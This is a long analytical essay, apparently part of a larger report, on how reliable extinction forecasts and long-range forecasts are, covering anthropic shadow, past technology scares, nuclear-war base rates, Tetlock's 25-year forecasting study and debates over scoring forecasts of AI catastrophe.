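### If nobody survives to keep the record

Every extinction forecast that people can look back on has failed, but this would be true however dangerous the world was, because no one would be left to look back on a correct one. It is therefore unclear how much we can infer about the risk of extinction from having survived. Most of the famous failed forecasts don't have this problem, because they predicted disasters, such as famines or bombing campaigns, that would have left many witnesses.

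Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, studied why survivors can underestimate the risk of natural disasters. Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption in that time, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also still be living on the 500 planets that had no eruption, making 550 inhabited planets in total. Only 50 of these, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore put the risk at 9% when it was 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

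If *P* is the chance of a disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the survivors' history understates the risk by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates drawn from history when the event would certainly have killed everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. Tegmark and Bostrom had already argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that four billion years of life on Earth do not by themselves show that planet-destroying events are rare.

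The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the conclusion leaves out the evidence of the survivors' own survival. People die out much faster on dangerous planets than on safe ones, so anyone with a long history behind them has good reason to think they live on a safe one.

Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. The true risk is either 50% or 1 in 11 per period and, as before, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among planets whose people last eleven periods, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the risk is 50%, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But people are about 280 times as likely to last eleven periods if the risk is 1 in 11. Together, these ratios favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1,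 so the historical frequency is a good guide.

Thomas has an analogy for the mistake. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only big fish learns nothing about small ones. But if an expert had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Human existence is more like the second net, because it depends on how dangerous the planet is, just as the mesh depends on the fish. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout. She would still have been there if humanity had died out, so survivorship does not bias her estimate. She has the same facts about eruptions as people on Earth, so it would be strange if they had to reach different answers.

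Fully defending this reply requires a view on how people should reason when they do not know which observer they are, and philosophers disagree about that. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not have to wait until they agree. This seems right, since otherwise the same doubts would apply to a coin toss whenever the result affected how many people were later born.

If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is evidence that natural extinction is rare. Neither side thinks it is much evidence about the risks from technology. Ćirković and colleagues note that deep history is generally a poor source of information about dangers people create, since humanity has lived with asteroids for its entire existence but with hydrogen bombs only since the 1950s.

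### Which earlier cases count?

There is very little sign that people expected trains or electricity to end the world, though those who dismiss warnings about AI sometimes say they did. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a lineman, John Feeks, died in front of a crowd in 1889. These were fears about injury, and some of them were reasonable. A few people did predict that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would end the world, and they went to court in 2008 to stop it, but physicists who had studied the question overwhelmingly considered it safe.

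Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium in April 2026, agrees about trains and electric light. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals discussed what would happen when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. Since 1918, however, he sees an almost unbroken series of such fears, about new weapons, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI. In his account, the public waits twenty or thirty years for each apocalypse and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

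Landau-Taylor's explanation is that people want such stories, so the number of predictions is better evidence about the audience than about the danger. If so, how much this should lower belief in the next warning depends on how often people raise the alarm about harmless technologies. Suppose, for illustration, that one new technology in a hundred would end civilisation unless people took precautions, and that people always raise the alarm about it. If they also raise the alarm about a tenth of the harmless technologies, any given alarm has about a 9% chance of being right. If they raise it about half of the harmless ones, the chance falls to 2%. Frequent false alarms make a warning weaker evidence, but it is worthless only if people raise the alarm just as readily when there is no danger.

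Most inventions, including some of the most disruptive, such as trains, never led people to predict the end of the world. If every invention had, another such prediction would be no evidence of danger. The list of predicted catastrophes is long partly because it counts several fears about the same thing, such as fallout and nuclear winter, separately.

Choosing other cases changes the answer again. Specialists' warnings that named a physical mechanism have a mixed record. Sagan was wrong about the smoke over Kuwait, but Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs. It would also be easy to list warnings that people wrongly ignored. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, but companies went on selling it for decades. A fair count would have to collect warnings before anyone knew how they turned out, and nobody seems to have done this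 for threats to civilisation.

Even a fair count would not settle the hardest choice, which is what to compare AI with. AI belongs among new technologies, most of which never threatened civilisation. It also belongs in the very small group that many leading specialists have said could cause extinction, where the main precedent is nuclear weapons and the outcome is still unknown. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. His strongest point, which the failed deadlines of the 1960s support, is the narrower one that people go from showing that a catastrophe is possible to assuming that it is near.

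### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Studying one danger over many years avoids having to decide which dangers are alike. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. TheVERY same calculation used for Snow's ten-year deadline gives the chance of 81 years without such use, again assuming the same risk every year. The last column of the table shows how probable someone should now consider each of the three levels of risk if they began by thinking them equally likely.

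| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Belief in this level of risk, starting from one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 1% | 44% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 67% |

The years without nuclear war almost rule out the highest risk. Such a record is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%, although the second risk is ten times as high. A person with the beliefs in the last column would still see a 24% chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years. By the usual 95% standard, the record excludes only yearly risks above about 3.6%.

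*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2004) raised the same problem about an American particle collider. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe partly because cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a risk high enough to produce one disaster on average over that time would still have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival is clear evidence only against risks that would have made survival unlikely.

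The nuclear record may be weaker evidence than the table implies, because some years were more dangerous than others. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If most of the risk came from, say, three crises with a one-in-three chance of war each, the world had a 30% chance of getting through all of them. The quiet years between them would then add very little evidence.

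### A danger with no record

A new danger has a much shorter track record. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the annual risk of an AI catastrophe had been 5% in the four years since, the chance of avoiding one would still have been 81%. With an annual risk of 0.1%, it would have been 99.6%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, whereas 81 years without one are 59 times as likely.

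Even this calculation overstates the evidence from the quiet years. Most end-of-civilisation scenarios involve systems more capable than any that existed then, so the period hardly tested them. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If a risk instead starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually, the chance of five safe years is 97%, but the chance of five more is only 29%. People living through the first five safe years would have seen nothing to distinguish this rising risk from one that was negligible and stayed that way.

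This removes one common argument for calm, but a short record is just as compatible with a risk of nearly zero, and it doesn't support putting the chance of catastrophe at 99% either. The history of false alarms is still a good reason to start from a low probability and to distrust short deadlines. Moving far from that starting point requires evidence about how the particular danger works. Chemists had that kind of evidence about CFCs by 1987, when they could measure chlorine destroying ozone over Antarctica while most of the layer was still intact.

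## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

False prophecies of disaster are a poor sample for judging how well people can forecast, because they are remembered for having failed. Forecasts of ordinary things, such as population, fuel use and new inventions, are a fairer sample. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The main finding was that old forecasts are hard to learn from, whether or not they came true.

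### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, may or may not count as such a machine, since it could only play chess. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005.

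Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 report predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true number, but the sources disagreed substantially and one left out 14-year-olds.

Past forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of their predictions right is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a terrible one if they were 90% sure. To measure skill, researchers need a baseline, such as how an educated outsider, or someone who simply extended the existing trend, would have done on the same questions, and usually there isn't one. Without it, they can't tell skill from easy questions, since anyone who predicts that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years will be right. Finally, few of these forecasters expected anyone to check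 their work, so they had little reason to be careful.

### A count of 435 forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), funded by Open Philanthropy, collected 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth*, and determined the outcomes of 435. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction. The 1972 forecast about carbon dioxide looked 28 years ahead, so this rule would allow an error of about eight years and count it as a success. Overall, about 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

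Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method did better than guessing. The statistical test does not support this conclusion, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion passed the test even though they succeeded 16% of the time, less often than the estimate for guessing. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find its baseline convincing.

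The study also found that distance made no difference to the success rate, which was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead and 36% for those more than twenty years ahead. But the rule for judging success allows distant forecasts a wider margin of error, three years either way at ten years and nine at thirty. By Mullins's figures, a random guess has a 12% chance of success at ten years and a 32% chance at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as chance, while those more than twenty years ahead did only slightly better than chance, if at all.

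The subject of a forecast mattered more: 41% of population forecasts and 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, but only 19% of economic ones did (17 of 91). Among forecasting methods, extending numerical trends did best, at 48%. The effects of subject and method are hard to separate, because more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did fairly badly on other subjects too, and all the expert-opinion forecasts in the comparison of methods came from one 1964 report. Even so, the economic result is a reason for caution about any prediction that depends on where wages, growth or investment will be in twenty years.

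### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published the verdicts of eight experts, who judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The experts gave high marks to the widespread use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to home televisions, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

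*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) compared this result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Their second list, of "less likely" innovations, had odds equivalent to 17–83%, which implies that they gave everything on the first list a higher chance than that. If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their average Brier score was 0.45. They would have scored 0.25 by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

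Kahn and Wiener said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although much of the book reads as if they were. It is also unclear how hard the innovations on their list were to predict, because nobody in 1967 asked other informed people to judge the same ones, so getting 45% of them right may have taken real insight. Their overconfidence is easier to establish, because it depends only on the gap between what they expected and what happened.

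### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well ordinary thoughtful people predict technology. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their science fiction rather than for correct predictions. Arb Research, a research firm, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and graded them. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions that reached thirty or more years ahead.

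| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the doubtful cases | Success rate with doubtful cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. But he also wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did much worse, and only one of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear result came true.

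In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky calls the three writers mediocre but not hopeless. He argues that people often get 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right and merely state them with too much confidence, as Kahn and Wiener did. Leech (2022), reporting on Arb's work in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly says that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had objected that nobody can see that far ahead.

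Critics who grade more strictly think futurists have a poor record, and most of the disagreement comes from a few choices about grading, such as how to treat near misses. Karnofsky excludes near misses and ambiguous cases, which gives the higher success rates in the table. A strict grader counts near misses as failures. In the table's last column, which is the strictest, every doubtful case is a failure, and this lowers the success rate for Asimov's predictions about technological capabilities from 73% to 48%.

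Graders also have to decide whether a vague or hedged statement counts as a prediction. Arb's graders marked as clearly right a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". A strict grader would exclude it, because the statement would not be false even if this never happened. Most of the predictions had no date, so the graders assumed each writer's typical time span.

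Marking rules matter even more for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is known for bold forecasts of accelerating progress. He has claimed a success rate of 86%. A colleague cited a list on Wikipedia to support that figure, but on a strict reading, only four of the 59 predictions on it that can be judged came true. Volunteers also graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from "true" to "false". The organiser pooled their grades, and Karnofsky relies on the totals, in which "false" and "weakly false" outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one. If the grades are averaged for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 are closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

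A small experiment suggests how much accuracy scores depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using almost the same rules as Arb. The model and Arb's graders agreed on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified, and the model was generally harsher.

A success rate of 35–45% on specific claims suggests that some thoughtful people can say something worthwhile about the distant future, which is Karnofsky's question, but that nobody should rely on their predictions as written, which is his critics' concern. Reliability matters more for a scenario in which several things must all happen. If a scenario has five steps and each has an independent 45% chance, the chance of all five is about 2%. The steps in a real scenario are seldom independent, so the true figure could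 be much higher, but a fair record on single predictions still doesn't make it likely that many will all come true.

### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

Much better evidence comes from a study whose forecasters gave probabilities on questions with clear answers. In research published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists struggled to outdo well-informed outsiders when predicting politics one to five years ahead. As a sideline to that project, he had asked some forecasters about longer periods. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

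Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would break away. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly but not too slowly. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so the answer to 12% of the 25-year nuclear questions was yes. The answer to 23% of the border questions was also yes, including those on Sudan, Kosovo and Ukraine.

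The researchers counted forecasters as specialists if they had worked professionally on the subject. Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in border disputes. The others were well-educated people from related fields. The table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores with those of two rules. One gives every event a probability of zero, and the other uses the rate at which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

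| Question | Specialists | Non-specialists | Always the true base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
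| Border changes, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, both groups did better than a rule based on how often the events actually happened, which the forecasters couldn't have known in advance. This is good evidence that some people can forecast world politics that far ahead.

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Across all three periods, the nuclear specialists had an average score of 0.034 and the non-specialists 0.057, where lower is better. Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097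 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The nuclear specialists knew about forces that Snow's 1960 forecast had left out. One forecaster reasoned in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were weakest.

The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of six percentage points over 25 years. Specialists overestimated it less than non-specialists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate dangers that made their own work seem important. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Both groups slightly underestimated how much borders would change.

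Accuracy fell as the forecast period grew longer, especially on questions about borders. The average Brier score rose by about 0.002 with each additional year on nuclear questions and 0.005 on border questions. Some of the error came from miscalculating how risk accumulates. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who saw a risk of at least 10% in the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies, apparently because they stayed too close to their first number.

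The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists put it at 11% and the non-specialists at 18%. No one used such a weapon, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-specialists' 0.73.

### How far the result stretches

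Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their test of expertise was crude, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

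The nuclear result also depends heavily on three countries. Pakistan and North Korea each appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 questions and at more than one time horizon, so there are fewer independent tests of skill than forecasts. One run of history isn't enough to tell whether the specialists understood something lasting about why countries build nuclear weapons or held views that happened to suit those decades.

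Much of the evidence on long-range forecasting also comes from work supported by Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's count, employed both Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, and helped to pay for the analysis of Tetlock's old forecasts. The results may still be right, and several were unwelcome to an organisation that wanted to plan for the long term. But few independent groups have tried to replicate them.

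### What makes a distant question predictable

The most successful forecasts concerned things that change slowly and have long statistical records, and population is the clearest example. In 1980 American officials forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Their task was easier because more than half of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

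The spread of nuclear weapons was predictable because only a couple of dozen countries were plausible candidates, several other countries had already built bombs, and a weapons programme takes years and is hard to hide. Borders were less predictable because they often move after a sudden war or the collapse of a government. Economic forecasts seem to have been the least accurate, although this may be partly due to weak methods.

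Some parts of the AI scenarios resemble the easier questions. Researchers can extend trends in computing power or test scores much as they would a population curve, and should expect to be roughly right for some years. Predicting the consequences of those trends is harder. Kurzweil often got the consequences wrong, and the scenarios depend on predicting them when they describe how firms, governments and voters would respond to machines that do not yet exist. An unprecedented transformation has no earlier cases from which to calculate a base rate, and no specialists who have seen one before. Muehlhauser thought that even Open Philanthropy's own forecasts might prove less accurate than those in Tetlock's research, partly because they often concerned events with no clear base rate.

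Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to their results to project accuracy beyond 25 years. On these curves, forecasts of border changes become no better than answering 50% to every question shortly after 50 years. Three time horizons are a weak basis for this projection, but some forecasts of AI risk do cover similar or longer periods. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI covered 49 years, and participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risk had to forecast as far as 2100.

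This uncertainty does not support the sceptics' view. A forecaster who predicted in 1997 that no border would change in the next 25 years would have done worse than either group in Tetlock's study.

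## Can anyone's skill at forecasting a rare, final event be measured?

Tetlock and colleagues could score their nuclear specialists' forecasts because several countries might acquire nuclear weapons and people would be left to check. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to compare it with the forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we therefore can't tell which forecasts of extinction from AI to trust.

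Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record is no reason to expect aliens, because it doesn't show any skill at forecasting alien landings. They think human extinction caused by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

People's estimates of the chance of such events also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of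 750,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 800.

### How many forecasts would it take?

To support their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. G knows just as much but never gives a probability below 1%, even when the true one is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

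Exaggerating the probability of a rare event worsens a forecaster's score very little, because the event hardly ever happens. The table shows the average scores that four forecasts would receive over a great many events, each with a true chance of 0.1%. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not | Average logarithmic score | Average Brier score |
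|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.0101 | 0.0146 | 0.00108 |
| 0.1% (the truth) | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 | 0.00100 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.0093 | 0.00100 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | Infinite | 0.00100 |

G's forecast of 1% is ten times too high, but it worsens G's logarithmic score by only about 0.007 and G's Brier score by only about 0.00008. G also differs from F on only one question in a hundred. Averaged over all questions, G's logarithmic score is worse by about 0.000025 and G's Brier score by about 0.0000003.

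Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, roughly 10,000 times the first gap and a million times the second. Its effect on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to the size of the first gap takes about a hundred million forecasts (10,000²), and reducing it to the size of the second takes about a trillion (1,000,000²). A more exact calculation of the 95% condition gives about two billion and two trillion.

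Most of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true chance below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such questions could need only about 1,000. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

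Research on weather forecasts supports both sides of this argument. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, reward honest forecasts. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that under any such rule, a forecast that is badly wrong about extremes can score almost as well as a perfect one.

But forecasts can also be tested on extreme events alone. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) examined 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow in central Europe. Two statistical methods had almost the same average score. When the researchers looked only at the wettest days, they found that the method with the slightly better average greatly underestimated the probability of extreme rain, while the other was much more reliable.

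Allen and colleagues could do this because even the wettest 0.5% of their data contained about 400 cases. No dataset contains that many cases of anything like human extinction. Researchers could test forecasters on rare disasters that leave survivors, such as large eruptions, but would then have to assume the same skill applies to AI.

### Do the scores reward exaggeration?

The logarithmic score can penalise underestimating a rare event far more than overestimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that a forecaster who is unsure about a small risk should report the higher end of the plausible range. If they are right, published estimates of AI risk would be too high even if every forecaster behaved rationally.

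This does not follow. If the event happens, a forecast that is ten times too low scores worse than one that is ten times too high, but in the table's example the event happens only once in a thousand times. On average, the forecast that is too high scores 0.0067 worse than the true probability, and the one that is too low scores 0.0014 worse. A forecast would have to be more than 2,000 times too low to score as badly on average as one that is ten times too high.

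Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Her best report under any proper score is the mean, 0.37%. Reporting 1% would give her a worse expected logarithmic score than reporting the median, 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that a proper score rewards the mean, but object that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". The mean is higher than the median here, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk, because 0.37% is the chance of the event given what she believes.

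Real forecasters may have other reasons to misreport. Lehmann (2024) notes in the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that proper scores guarantee honesty only from people who care about their average reward and not about risk. A forecaster who fears one terrible score might well report a higher probability than they believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that some forecasting websites' scoring systems reward people for copying the crowd.

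For extinction itself, the incentive is instead to understate the risk. Lehmann points out that an expert who will be paid only if there is no catastrophe does best by reporting a probability of zero, whatever the true risk. The scoring rules therefore give no general reason to think that forecasts of extinction are too high.

### Predicting other people's predictions

Researchers can score a forecast against other forecasts when they can't score it against the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median answer. The hope is that the easiest way to guess what careful people will say is to work out the right answer.

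Their own example shows that this depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can win if everyone chooses it, so all three might settle on 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same number, their best strategy is to do it too.

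The method therefore needs at least one conscientious forecaster whom the others know about, a large enough prize, and evidence that leads careful people to the same answer. In the mathematical model behind it, Karger and colleagues also assume that each person's information is unbiased. If everyone shares a bias, the median will be biased too, and the forecasters whose bias is closest to the group's will score best.

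Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters (generalists who had excelled in earlier tournaments), and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

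This is good evidence that predicting a panel's forecasts can motivate people as well as predicting the actual outcome does. However, as Lehmann notes, the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy against real outcomes, and a panel forecasting extinction could not do that.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). Their combined median forecast for total deaths that year was 280,000, but the true number was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

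Lehmann calls the evidence for this family of methods "sparse and weak". In one experiment with a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people paid a fixed fee answered more honestly. A more encouraging study found that scoring people against the crowd's combined forecast improved their estimates of low-probability events about as much as scoring them with the Brier score did.

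Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method can work for AI extinction, because there is little evidence to lead careful people to the same answer. Once a tournament publishes its median, later forecasters can also start from that number, so a future panel might agree closely without having learned anything.

### Asking about something nearer

Another approach is to break a distant forecast into parts, some of which will resolve soon. Let *X* be extinction and *A* some nearer event, such as a major cyberattack carried out by AI. A consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy:

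P(*X*) = P(*A*) × P(*X* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*X* if not *A*)

Researchers can score P(*A*) within a few years and see whether forecasters then change their estimate of *X* as they said they would, but they can't score the two conditional forecasts of extinction. The approach therefore assumes that the nearer event is informative about the distant one, and that people who forecast the first well also understand how it leads to the second.

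There is good evidence that forecasters can show skill on questions that can be scored, both in the near term and, in Tetlock's study, over 25 years. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecaster's past success in predicting AI milestones is evidence that they will predict later ones well. But they warn that the questions often measure the wrong thing. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

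The link to extinction has much less support. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest rewarding people for predicting which nearer-term questions other forecasters will find most informative. This helps to choose questions, but it again relies on forecasters' opinions. They acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

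Chains of conditional forecasts can also contain errors that are hard to see. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. He later admitted this was far too low. titotal thinks Silver's mistake was probably to ignore how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next.

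Conditional forecasts do not show what a policy would achieve. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a mask mandate would save lives but forecasts more deaths under one, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, someone might see a higher chance of catastrophe if governments halt AI development, because a halt would suggest that something had already gone wrong.

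### What the numbers are still good for

Molly Hickman worked at Metaculus and so had a professional interest in forecasting. She replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful even for events with no clear precedent, because people will make claims about the future anyway and words are vaguer than numbers. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports Tetlock's complaint that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

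Hickman also argues that we can learn how people are reasoning from the numbers they give. She imagines one person who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person raises their estimate to one in a thousand, and the second raises theirs only to 10.2%. The difference makes sense because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%.

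The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the total they started with. This mistake in the example supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also argues that probabilities make decisions more disciplined. Officials can decide in advance how much risk they will accept and which warning signs would change their minds, then follow how forecasts move. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. But that question resolved within weeks, so it shows that probabilities are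 useful when people can check them. Hickman gives good reasons for stating a probability of extinction, but no way to tell whether 1% is closer to the truth than 0.01%.

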